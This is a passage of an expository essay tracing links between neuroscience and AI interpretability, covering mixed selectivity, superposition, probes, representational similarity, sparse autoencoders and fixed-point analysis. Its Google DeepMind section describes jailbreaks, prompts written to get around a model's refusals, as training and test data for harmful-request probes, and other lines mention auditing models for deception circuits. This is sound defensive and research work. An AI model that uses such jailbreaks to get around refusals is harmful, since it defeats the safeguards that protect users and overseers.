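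In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues looked for this kind of mixing in recordings from 237 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects in sequence and had to remember the objects and their order. The first was one of four objects and the second one of the remaining three. The memory test was either recognition or recall, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. One neuron, for example, responded when object C came first, and more strongly if the task was recognition.

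A neuron is usually called selective for the task if its average firing rate over all twelve object sequences differs between recognition and recall. The team removed this selectivity from every neuron by adding noise that made the two averages equal but preserved the differences between individual conditions. (Hu and colleagues describe this as excluding the selective neurons, but all the neurons stayed in the analysis.) A neuron might now fire more during recall if C came first and less if D came first, with no difference on average. A linear classifier that read the whole population could still tell the two tasks apart. Its accuracy was at chance early in the trial, but improved as the monkey had more to remember and was higher with more neurons. So a researcher who checked each neuron separately for a difference in average rate would have concluded that the information was missing.

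The team then asked how many of the 2²⁴ (about 17 million) ways of dividing the 24 conditions into two groups a linear readout could learn. It could learn essentially all of them from the prefrontal population, but fewer than 2⁸ (256) from a simulated population in which each neuron encoded one variable. The prefrontal result depends on combining neurons recorded at different times. It also depends on extra neurons that the team made by relabelling the objects in real recordings, because 237 neurons were too few.

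When the monkeys made mistakes on recall trials, the number of possible divisions dropped sharply, and the nonlinear part of the mixing accounted for the drop. This fits the idea that the monkeys needed the mixing to do the task, but it is still a correlation, because nobody disrupted the mixing to see whether mistakes followed.

*New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports that researchers have found little purely linear mixing in recordings. Tye and colleagues now consider neurons that encode a single variable "more of an exception than the rule", found mostly where signals enter the sensory systems or leave the motor systems. This view was slow to win acceptance, and someone at a major meeting accused one of them of turning the cortex into a bowl of porridge. Mixing also has drawbacks. A code that keeps every situation distinct makes it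 hard for an animal to apply what it learned in one situation to a similar one. The number of possible mixtures also grows so fast with the number of variables that no circuit could hold them all at once.

### Three features in two dimensions

Interpretability researchers have found neurons that respond to many things in image networks and language models. In one attempt to label GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons automatically, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each, but only 5,203 of these captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity, according to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*. Superposition is the leading explanation for why neurons respond to many things.

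Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show when superposition happens. Each input was a list of invented features, every one of them zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list $x$ into a shorter one, $h$, and then reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^{T}h + b)$$

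Each column of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature. To read a feature back, the network measures how far $h$ extends along that feature's direction, adds a constant and sets any negative result to zero.

The network had to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions, and the number it kept depended on how rarely the features were active. When all of them were usually active, it kept only the two most important. When each was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

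For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120° apart:

$$W_1 = (1,\, 0), \quad W_2 = (-0.5,\, 0.87), \quad W_3 = (-0.5,\, -0.87)$$

Suppose only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, and the constants are zero. Then $h = (1, 0)$. The three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and after the cut-off they are 1, 0 and 0. The network has stored three features in two dimensions and, for this input, recovered their values exactly.

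If the first and second features are both active at 1, their directions add up to $h = (0.5, 0.87)$, and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the cut-off, the network outputs both features at half strength. If all three features are active at 1, their directions cancel, so $h$ is (0, 0) and every reading is zero.

Superposition is useful when such collisions are rare. If each of the three features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, only about 5% of inputs with at least one active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, that share rises to 57%, and the network would perform better if it represented only two of the features, without interference.

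A second experiment connected this to polysemantic units. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 units to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were common, each unit responded to only one. As the features became rarer, a few units became polysemantic, and when each feature was active in only one in a thousand inputs, all of them were.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the paper's basic results, so there is little doubt that superposition happens in networks like these. The evidence that it happens in full-sized networks was indirect. Elhage and colleagues pointed out, for instance, that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic units in its later layers, where features should be rarer. They also suspected that the tidy shapes arose partly because most features in their set-up were equally common and unrelated to one another.

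Polysemantic units can also arise without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small network that multiplies two numbers, $x$ and $y$. One way to do it uses the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$$

so some units respond to $x + y$ and others to $x - y$. A researcher who varied one input at a time would find units that respond to two unrelated things, yet there are only two features and more than enough units. The post concedes that it has no confirmed case of this in a real model and that superposition probably causes much of the polysemanticity researchers see. But the distinction matters in practice, because a method that merely rotates activations onto better axes can sort out the multiplying network and can't sort out three features in two dimensions.

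### Expansion and compression

Mixed selectivity and superposition both produce neurons that respond to several things, but they have nearly opposite effects on dimensionality. Nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal neurons spread three variables over as many as 24 dimensions, while linear overlap in the toy networks packed many features into fewer dimensions. The two fields can also classify the same neuron differently. The neuron that fires only when A′ follows A is mixed by a neuroscientist's definition, but an interpretability researcher might well call it monosemantic, with "A followed by A′" as its one feature.

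Elhage and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in the term "distributed representation". Suppose a brain must represent sixteen pictures that combine four shapes with four colours. It could use four shape neurons and four colour neurons, or four neurons whose on-off patterns give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Neuroscientists have called both codes distributed. The first code breaks each picture into independent features, while the second packs many items into few neurons, and only the second corresponds to superposition. Elhage and colleagues also found little discussion in the neuroscience they had read of how often features occur together, which determines whether superposition is worthwhile. For example, an arm can reach for only one of several distant targets at a time, so the neural patterns for different targets can overlap a lot.

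Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers also view mixing differently. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) describe specialised neurons as a limitation, because a linear readout of them can't produce many of the responses that depend on several variables. Interpretability researchers usually describe polysemantic units as a problem to solve. But Elhage and colleagues agree that mixing benefits the system, and they suggest that superposition may in effect make a model much bigger. The disagreement is mostly about researchers' goals. Elhage and colleagues hoped to list every feature in a model, so that someone could eventually say with confidence that it has no circuit for deceiving people. Superposition makes such a list very hard to produce, and recovering the features became a research programme of its own. Neuroscientists don't need such a list to study what a downstream neuron could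 do with the activity it receives.

### Probes, and information that nothing uses

A probe does for a network's layer what the population vector does for motor cortex, except that a training procedure chooses the weights. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations carry the number of a sentence's subject, singular or plural. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand labelled sentences and records the activations $a$ for each. A program then looks for weights $w$ and a constant $c$ that make

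$$w \cdot a + c$$

positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. The test is how often this works on sentences the program has not seen. Probes can find variables that no single unit represents cleanly. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites work by Wes Gurnee and colleagues in which probes restricted to a few units recovered concepts cleanly from combinations of polysemantic ones.

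A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In the earlier example of the four motor neurons, suppose the only downstream cell subtracts the third neuron's rate from the first's to distinguish left from right. A probe on all four neurons would also recover up and down perfectly, though nothing downstream depends on that information.

This happens in real systems. In a 2018 study of human vision cited by Hu and colleagues, Grootswagers and colleagues could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. In Rigotti's monkeys, a classifier could identify both objects from prefrontal activity as accurately on the recall trials the monkeys got wrong as on those they got right. A loss of that information therefore can't explain the mistakes, and something must have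 gone wrong in how the rest of the brain used it or in some other part of the code.

For language models, Hu and colleagues cite two papers from 2021. Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode linguistic properties even when their training task does not need them. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy does not reliably indicate how much the model's behaviour depends on the information the probe decodes. Researchers usually address this by removing or changing the information and checking whether the behaviour changes.

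A failed probe is also hard to interpret. In the picture-matching task, the first two neurons together determine whether the pictures match, but a linear probe on them fails for the same reason the downstream neuron did. A more powerful, nonlinear probe would succeed, but it would compute the match itself, so its success would be weak evidence that the brain or network had done so. This is a good argument for keeping probes simple, and for concluding from a negative result only that the information isn't linearly readable from the neurons probed.

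### Comparing whole representations

Researchers often want to know whether two systems, such as a monkey's visual cortex and an image network, represent the world in similar ways. They can't compare the two neuron by neuron, because no one knows which neuron corresponds to which unit. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues set out in 2008, avoids this problem by comparing how each system represents the relationships between stimuli.

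The researcher shows both systems the same pictures and measures how much each system's responses differ between every pair of pictures. Say the brain's responses to a cat and a dog differ by 1, to a cat and a car by 4, and to a dog and a car by 5. In the network, the same differences are 2, 7 and 9. The two lists correlate at more than 0.99, so the systems treat the pictures alike, even though one may have 200 neurons and the other 5,000 units. Real studies use far more pictures. Rotating either system's activations changes none of these distances, so the method suits a transformer's residual stream, where no individual coordinate is special.

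Machine learning researchers use methods closely related to RSA. One is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019. Like RSA, it compares tables of similarities between inputs. Another approach uses linear regression to predict one system's activity from another's and measures how accurate the predictions are.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, argue that all three methods mislead anyone who wants to know whether two systems represent the same features. Their reasoning starts from the same picture as the toy networks, with features stored along directions in a smaller space. Let $G = W^{T}W$ be the table of overlaps between a network's feature directions. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, RSA and the linear version of CKA both approach

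$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}$$

as the number of stimuli grows. The top line multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line scales the score so that identical tables get 1. The features themselves have dropped out, and only the way each network packs them is left.

In the triangle example, network *a* stores three features at 120° to one another, so each feature overlaps with itself by 1 and with each of the others by −0.5. Network *b* stores the same three features in two dimensions, but with the first two in opposite directions and the third at right angles to both. The overlap is therefore −1 between the first two features and 0 between the other pairs. The numerator is 4 and the denominator is $\sqrt{4.5 \times 5}$, so the score is 0.84 rather than 1, even though the two networks represent exactly the same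 features.

Heavier compression makes this much worse. If two networks each pack 1,000 features into 100 units along unrelated random directions, the formula gives a score of about 0.09. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, pairs of networks that shared only some of their features even scored higher than more compressed pairs that shared all of them. This may help explain why larger models tend to look more alike, since they may simply compress less.

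In the simulations, the original features were mostly recoverable. When Liu and colleagues recovered them with sparse autoencoders before making the comparison, the scores rose much closer to 1. They then tested real image networks, DINO and CLIP. In most comparisons, the features recovered from one network predicted the other's activity better than the first network's raw activations did. However, they trained the autoencoders partly to reconstruct the other network's activations and gave them twice as many dimensions as the raw activity. Either choice could raise the score in a network without superposition, so the result is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks.

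The mathematics is sound, and Liu and colleagues are right to warn that a low score doesn't necessarily mean different features. It is unclear how much this matters for brains. They tested no biological recordings, and random, unrelated directions are the worst case. They acknowledge that some tuning, from complex cells in V1 to face-selective cells, is strikingly similar across individuals and species. RSA measures similarity in the activity as it stands, and they don't claim that it is broken. It may be the right measure for a neuroscientist interested in what a downstream neuron can read out.

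### Borrowed and reinvented

RSA is the clearest example here of a method borrowed from neuroscience. The paper by Liu and colleagues shows influence partly running the other way. The group, based mainly at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory with a co-author at Anthropic, used an idea from interpretability to criticise a neuroscientist's tool.

Superposition seems to be mostly a reinvention, though the researchers who arrived at it soon recognised its similarity to earlier ideas. Neuroscientists were already discussing in the 1960s how many things a single neuron responds to, but *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* traces the modern discussion to people who looked inside artificial networks and found units they couldn't explain. Elhage and colleagues say the idea isn't new and relate it to population codes and to compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that shows when a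 short list of measurements is enough to recover a long list that is mostly zeros. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), on the features of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, gives a similar history and finds the modern notion in early work on word embeddings. Elhage and colleagues did draw on vision research for their assumption that features are rare, which they justified partly by citing Bruno Olshausen's work on the statistics of natural images.

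The idea that features are directions has a separate history. Elhage and colleagues illustrate it with a result on word embeddings by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding that for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The population vector is an obvious precedent, but it is not the example they give. The evidence doesn't settle whether either field learned from the other about probes and the gap between information that can be decoded and information that is used. Hu and colleagues present the two fields' warnings side by side, which shows only that both fields needed them.

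With mixed selectivity, much of the borrowing was by neuroscience from machine learning. According to Tye and colleagues, Frank Rosenblatt's original perceptron, an early learning network, already had a layer of randomly connected units that mixed their inputs so that a simple readout could classify them. Support vector machines, a later classification method, rely on the same idea. Rigotti, Fusi and colleagues used this reasoning to explain why the monkeys' prefrontal neurons seemed so disorderly.

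## Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

The most widely used method for recovering features from superposition goes back to a 1996 model of the visual cortex, developed to explain why simple cells respond to edges.

### A model of the visual cortex

Several researchers suspected that the receptive fields of simple cells, each tuned to one place, orientation and level of detail, suit the statistics of natural scenes. They trained learning algorithms on photographs, hoping to get similar receptive fields, but no algorithm had produced a full set. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions that capture as much variation as possible, gives patterns that spread across the whole image patch, and most look nothing like a simple cell's receptive field.

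Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), started from the guess that any one natural image contains only a few elements from a large set. Their model rebuilds an image patch $I$ as a weighted sum of patterns, $\sum_i a_i\phi_i$. Apart from a scaling constant, the cost to minimise is

$$E = \sum_{\text{pixels}}\Big(I - \sum_i a_i\phi_i\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

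The first term is the error in the rebuilt image. The second is a penalty on activity, which is higher when the activity is spread across many patterns. Olshausen and Field tried three versions of $S$, including the absolute value $|a|$, with similar results. With $|a|$, the penalty is 1 for one pattern active at 1, but about 1.41 for two patterns active at about 0.71 each, even though the squared activities add up to the same total. For each patch, the program searches for the best coefficients $a_i$ with the patterns held fixed. It then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches.

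Olshausen and Field first tried this on artificial images built from known elements, and the program recovered the elements even when they overlapped. They then trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of the American Northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the patterns were small, oriented and selective for one scale. They were somewhat stubbier than the receptive fields of simple cells, which are roughly twice as long as they are wide, while the patterns were about 1.3 times as long.

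Preserving information and keeping the code sparse are together enough to produce receptive fields much like those of simple cells. That doesn't prove that the brain optimizes for them. The model also didn't explain, for example, why some simple cells prefer one direction of motion or why neurons at later stages respond so nonlinearly.

A year later, Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, focused on codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions. The elements of such a code must overlap, so many combinations can reconstruct the same image, and the preference for sparseness determines which one is used. The same problem arises in interpreting a network in superposition, where many combinations of overlapping features could produce the same activations.

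### The sparse autoencoder

In the 1996 model, the input is an image and the coefficients stand for neurons. Interpretability researchers feed in the activity of the units themselves and treat the coefficients as features. Their usual tool, the sparse autoencoder, has an encoder that turns an activation vector $x$ into feature values $f$, and a decoder that turns those back into an approximation of $x$:

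$$f = \max(0,\; W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary, one direction per feature, and there are usually several times as many columns as dimensions. Training minimises

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

over a very large number of activation vectors. This is Olshausen and Field's cost with $|a|$ as the charge for activity, except that features can't be negative. Researchers also keep every dictionary column at length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could dodge the penalty by shrinking all its feature values and lengthening the directions to compensate.

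The three directions from the earlier triangle, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), are 120° apart. Suppose the encoder uses the same directions, with $b_e$ at −0.1 for each feature, $b_d$ at zero and $\lambda$ at 0.2. If the network's second feature is active at 2, the vector $x$ is (−1, 1.73).

The encoder measures how far $x$ extends along each direction and gets −1, 2 and −1. It adds the −0.1 and sets negative results to zero, which leaves 0, 1.9 and 0. The decoder multiplies the second direction by 1.9 and returns (−0.95, 1.65). The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, so the loss is 0.39.

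Feature values of 1, 3 and 1 would rebuild $x$ perfectly, because the three directions cancel when added in equal amounts. But their penalty is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so training favours the solution with one feature. The penalty also makes the autoencoder learn feature values slightly below the true ones. Here, the true value of 2 would give a loss of 0.40, slightly worse than 0.39.

Now suppose the first two features are both active at 1, so that $x$ = (0.5, 0.87). The encoder outputs 0.4, 0.4 and 0, for a loss of 0.52. Olshausen and Field searched for the best coefficients for every image, and a search of that kind would reach 0.8, 0.8 and 0 here, for a loss of 0.36. The encoder's single pass is the first step of one such search, and further steps would raise the first two coefficients to 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.75.

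In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used what they called a weak algorithm for two reasons. It took little enough compute to train on billions of vectors. They also worried, in a concern that applies to probes too, that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself can't access, because the network's layers can't run a long search.

### How the method reached language models

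Olshausen himself co-authored an early paper in this line of work, *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which split the vectors for single words into more elementary factors. It cites the 1996 and 1997 papers as sources of its method.

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues moved on to BERT, a 12-layer transformer. Olshausen was again a co-author, as was the machine learning researcher Yann LeCun. They fitted one dictionary to the activations of all the layers and, as in 1996, searched for the best coefficients for each vector. One factor responded to every sense of the word "left" in the lowest layer, but by layer 4 its strongest responses were all to the verb, as in "he left the house". A classifier that used only this factor's activation distinguished the verb from other uses about as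 well as a BERT model trained to label parts of speech. Another, unexpected factor responded to measurements given in two units, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)".

Yun and colleagues cite no neuroscience, but their paper is linked to the field through their coauthor Olshausen, who worked at Berkeley's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, and through their citation of Zhang and colleagues.

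In 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested using dictionary learning to extract features from superposition. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge then tried sparse autoencoders and published an interim report. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues built on that report in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and noted the similarity to Yun and colleagues' work. They described finding a network's features as equivalent to sparse dictionary learning, citing Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper. They also cited the pair's 2004 review when mentioning that others had used similar methods to understand neurons in the visual cortex.

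Bricken and colleagues worked on the same idea in parallel at Anthropic. They credit Sharkey's group with focusing on sparse autoencoders, mention theories of neural coding among many related fields, and thank Olshausen for comments on a draft. In its summary of the paper, Anthropic describes the work as following earlier efforts in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics. But Bricken and colleagues' argument for why the method should work rests mainly on toy networks and compressed sensing.

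Judged by citations and acknowledgements, this is a direct borrowing, and Cunningham and colleagues document it best. The interpretability researchers took the mathematics and the accompanying guess that the world consists of many things that are each rarely present, but they did not need the finding about simple cells.

### What the dictionaries contained

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 units. One unit responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion activation vectors, and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responded to DNA sequences, another to Hebrew, and another to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. No single unit was equivalent to the DNA feature.

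To check that these weren't lucky examples, a member of the team scored how well an explanation fitted each of a random sample of features and units, on a scale from 0 to 14, without knowing which were features and which were units. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for units. The team also trained a second transformer from a different random start and fitted a dictionary to it. The typical feature's activations had a correlation of 0.72 with those of its closest match in the second dictionary, compared with 0.46 for units.

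Cunningham and colleagues worked with Pythia, a family of small language models, and automated the scoring of features. GPT-4 wrote a description of each feature, an older model used the description to predict the feature's activations on other text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The features scored higher than the directions found by PCA and other standard methods, clearly in the early layers but hardly at all in the last one. One feature fired only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's". Cunningham and colleagues also edited the model's activations to make it complete a sentence with a different name, which required changing fewer features than principal components.

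Automated scores were a poor guide to what a network had learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the result. The median automated score of these features was higher than that of features from the original network. Many of them fired on a single token, which made them very easy to describe. The two sets of features differed in their effects on the output. Given a feature's description, a language model could pick out the tokens that the feature promotes about 74% of the time for the original network, but only 50% of the time, the chance rate, for the shuffled one. This control is the best evidence in the paper that the features reflect what the network learned and aren't just patterns in the text.

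The dictionaries also missed a good deal of the information in the activations. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of the smallest Pythia model with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of plausible next tokens) rose from 25 to 40. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and their largest preserved 94.5%. They warned against reading much into such figures, because a transformer trained from scratch with a much smaller layer could score about as well.

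### Different dictionaries from the same model

The features in a dictionary depend on its size. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 in a dictionary of 512 features and three in a dictionary of 4,096. One of the three fired more on letters and another on digits, and the third puzzled them until they noticed that it fired on base64 that decodes to readable text. They suggested that a small dictionary summarizes the features in a larger one, in which case the exact size matters little.

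Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argued that larger dictionaries don't simply get closer to the true list of features. They inserted features from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary and found that many of the large dictionary's features weren't elementary, but combinations of features from a smaller one. They advised researchers to choose whichever size suits the task, or to look for the basic units some other way.

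Dictionaries of the same size differ too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, different runs shared only 30% of their features. This low overlap was a serious problem because Bricken and colleagues had taken the recurrence of features as a sign that they were real.

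Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which features fail to reappear when an autoencoder is trained again. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2, and counted how often each feature in one autoencoder had a close match in the others. On average, a feature reappeared about 75% of the time, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every autoencoder, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

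Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed more unstable features to make the comparison fair, because those features fire less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial properties of the text. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, whose descriptions were more often about phrases.

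Taken together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same plane using different axes, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data, where the autoencoders found the right region but not the individual features inside it.

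This is a good explanation of why features vary, but it helps less with interpreting them than it seems to. The region covered by the unstable features still had an effective size of around 60% of all the available dimensions, and we learn little about what any one direction means from knowing that something lies within it. Gerasimov and colleagues' practical result may matter more. They pooled features from many runs and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary.

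### Google DeepMind's test on a practical task

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary against. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a different test, reasoning that if sparse autoencoders were on the way to being very useful, they should already help with some task that people care about for other reasons.

They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. The training data included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and the final test used jailbreaks and datasets that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe can pick up any accidental difference between harmful and harmless training examples. The team expected a probe restricted to a few interpretable features to rely less on such differences and so do better on the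 new data.

Instead, the linear probe did better. Its AUROC on the unfamiliar data, which is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 0.999. A probe on the single best feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which draw on all the features, also did worse on unfamiliar data, so some relevant information had been lost in the reconstruction.

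The features did help the team find flaws in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team removed this and similar flaws before comparing the methods, and the cleaner data also helped the linear probe. They acknowledged that other researchers had found such flaws by simpler means.

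One task isn't enough to judge sparse autoencoders, and a probe trained on labelled examples has an obvious advantage when the labels exist. Smith and colleagues weren't sure why the autoencoders had done poorly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoders may have learned those concepts badly. But other groups had reported disappointing results on probing, steering and making models forget things, and the shortage of clear successes worried the team more than any one failure. They made research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had put too much effort into them. They had the same doubt about related methods such as transcoders, which use sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input.

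### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Researchers have changed the design a good deal since 2023. Many autoencoders now use a rule called TopK, which keeps only the largest few dozen feature values and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features, so these autoencoders don't need a penalty that shrinks every value. JumpReLU autoencoders instead learn a separate threshold for each feature. But Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries varied more between runs than the older kind.

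Several papers have tried to make dictionaries more repeatable. Some groups train several autoencoders and combine them, while others tie the features to examples in the data or train on text generated by the model itself. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) proposes a penalty on the autoencoder's weights. The central difficulty remains that "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility", as the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts it.

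The most damaging recent result comes from tests on artificial data with known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation. Olshausen and Field's algorithm passed their own tests of this kind in 1996, but on much simpler data. Training rewards good reconstruction, which evidently isn't enough to identify the features.

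Sparse autoencoders are still in regular use. In 2026, Munigety used them to study name features, and Liu and colleagues used them to study similarity between networks. But the hope that a dictionary lists the model's real parts has weakened. In November 2026, Hu and colleagues counted features among the mechanisms that the evidence leaves underdetermined, and suggested that the reproducible regions may be a better level at which to describe what a model does. Researchers can still use sparse autoencoders to search a model or a dataset for something unexpected, but can't rely on them for the complete inventory needed to rule out a circuit for deception.

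### Back to recordings from brains

Neuroscientists have also used sparse autoencoders to study neurons with mixed selectivity. A dopamine neuron, for instance, may respond to both a stimulus's salience (how noticeable it is) and its value (how good it is). The two responses overlap in time, and averaging over many trials blurs them together.

A Harvard group that includes Demba Ba built a sparse autoencoder for such recordings and described it in the journal *Neuron* in March 2025. Their method, DUNL (Deconvolutional Unrolled Neural Learning), treats a neuron's activity as a sum of short, stereotyped responses. In simplified form, the expected activity at time $t$ is

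$$r(t) \approx \sum_k\sum_j a_{kj}\,h_k(t - t_{kj})$$

Each $h_k$ is the shape of one kind of response, such as a quick rise followed by a slow fall. It occurs at times $t_{kj}$ with strengths $a_{kj}$. The autoencoder has to learn the shapes and find when each one occurred and how strongly. The code is sparse because each kind of response happens only occasionally. The design is convolutional, meaning that the same shape can appear at any time, whereas a dictionary learned from a language model's activations treats each activation vector separately.

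The encoder is also closer to the original sparse coding. "Unrolled" means that the group turned the steps of a search for the best coefficients into the layers of a network. In the earlier example with two active features, an ordinary sparse autoencoder stops at 0.4, while such an encoder would continue to 0.6 and 0.7.

According to Ba, DUNL separated the salience and value components of dopamine neurons' responses in single neurons on single trials. The group also used it to detect whisker stimulation from thalamic neurons, to sort responses to randomly timed puffs of odour in the olfactory cortex, and to describe dopamine signals across the striatum while animals behaved naturally. As with a language model's features, a person still has to decide what each component means, and Ba asks whether the components are the true ones.

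Ba also writes that sparse autoencoders became popular for language models "subsequent to our work". The *Neuron* paper came out more than a year after the papers by Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues, so the claim can hold only if "our work" includes the several years of Harvard research that led up to it. Even if that research came first, it doesn't seem to have been the source of the language-model work, since Cunningham and colleagues cite Sharkey's report, Yun and colleagues, and Olshausen and Field, but not the Harvard group.

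## Low-dimensional dynamics and curved representations

A sparse dictionary describes a network's activity one vector at a time. Neuroscientists who take the dynamical view follow the state of a neural population, meaning the activity of all its neurons, from one moment to the next. Over a second or two, the state traces a path through a space with one dimension per neuron, and the connections between neurons determine where it goes next.

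A fixed point is a state that stays the same unless an input changes it. If the state returns to a fixed point after any small push, the point is stable, and neuroscientists call it an attractor. A saddle is a fixed point that is stable in some directions and unstable in others. A line attractor is a continuous row of fixed points. After a push, the state returns to the line but can come to rest anywhere along it, so its position can store a quantity. Sebastian Seung used the idea in 1996 to explain how the brain keeps the eyes still.

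### Finding fixed points

Neuroscientists often model brain circuits with recurrent neural networks, in which the units' outputs at one step are among their inputs at the next. Training teaches such a network what to do without prescribing how. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to find out. Let $F(x)$ be the velocity of the state at point $x$, with any input held constant. Their method minimises half the squared speed:

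$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(x)|^2$$

$q$ is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the state moves slowly. A program repeatedly starts from different states that the network visits during its task and adjusts $x$ to reduce $q$. This search can find saddles, which a researcher would miss by running the network until it settled.

The next step is to linearise the dynamics near a fixed point, where a matrix describes quite accurately how a small displacement changes. Along the matrix's eigenvectors, a displacement only changes in size. In a network that updates in steps, the eigenvalue is the factor by which the displacement is multiplied at each step. An eigenvalue of 1 preserves the displacement, and one of 0.5 halves it every time.

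Take an invented network of two units, $a$ and $b$. At each step, each unit keeps three quarters of its activity and receives a quarter of the other's, and an input $u$ goes to the first unit only:

$$a_{t+1} = 0.75a_t + 0.25b_t + u_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = 0.25a_t + 0.75b_t$$

Without input, the velocity is the next state minus the current one, which gives $q = (a-b)^2/16$. This is zero wherever the two units are equal, so the fixed points form a line. Along the line, the eigenvalue is 1. In the direction that raises one unit and lowers the other, it is 0.5. Starting from zero, the inputs +1, +1 and −1 have these effects:

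| Input | Unit *a* | Unit *b* | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 | −0.25 |
| none | 0.4375 | 0.5625 | 1 | −0.125 |

The sum of the two units is always the running total of the inputs, while the difference between them fades and both end up at 0.5. The network is simply adding its inputs, but someone who recorded only one unit would see a puzzling sequence of values.

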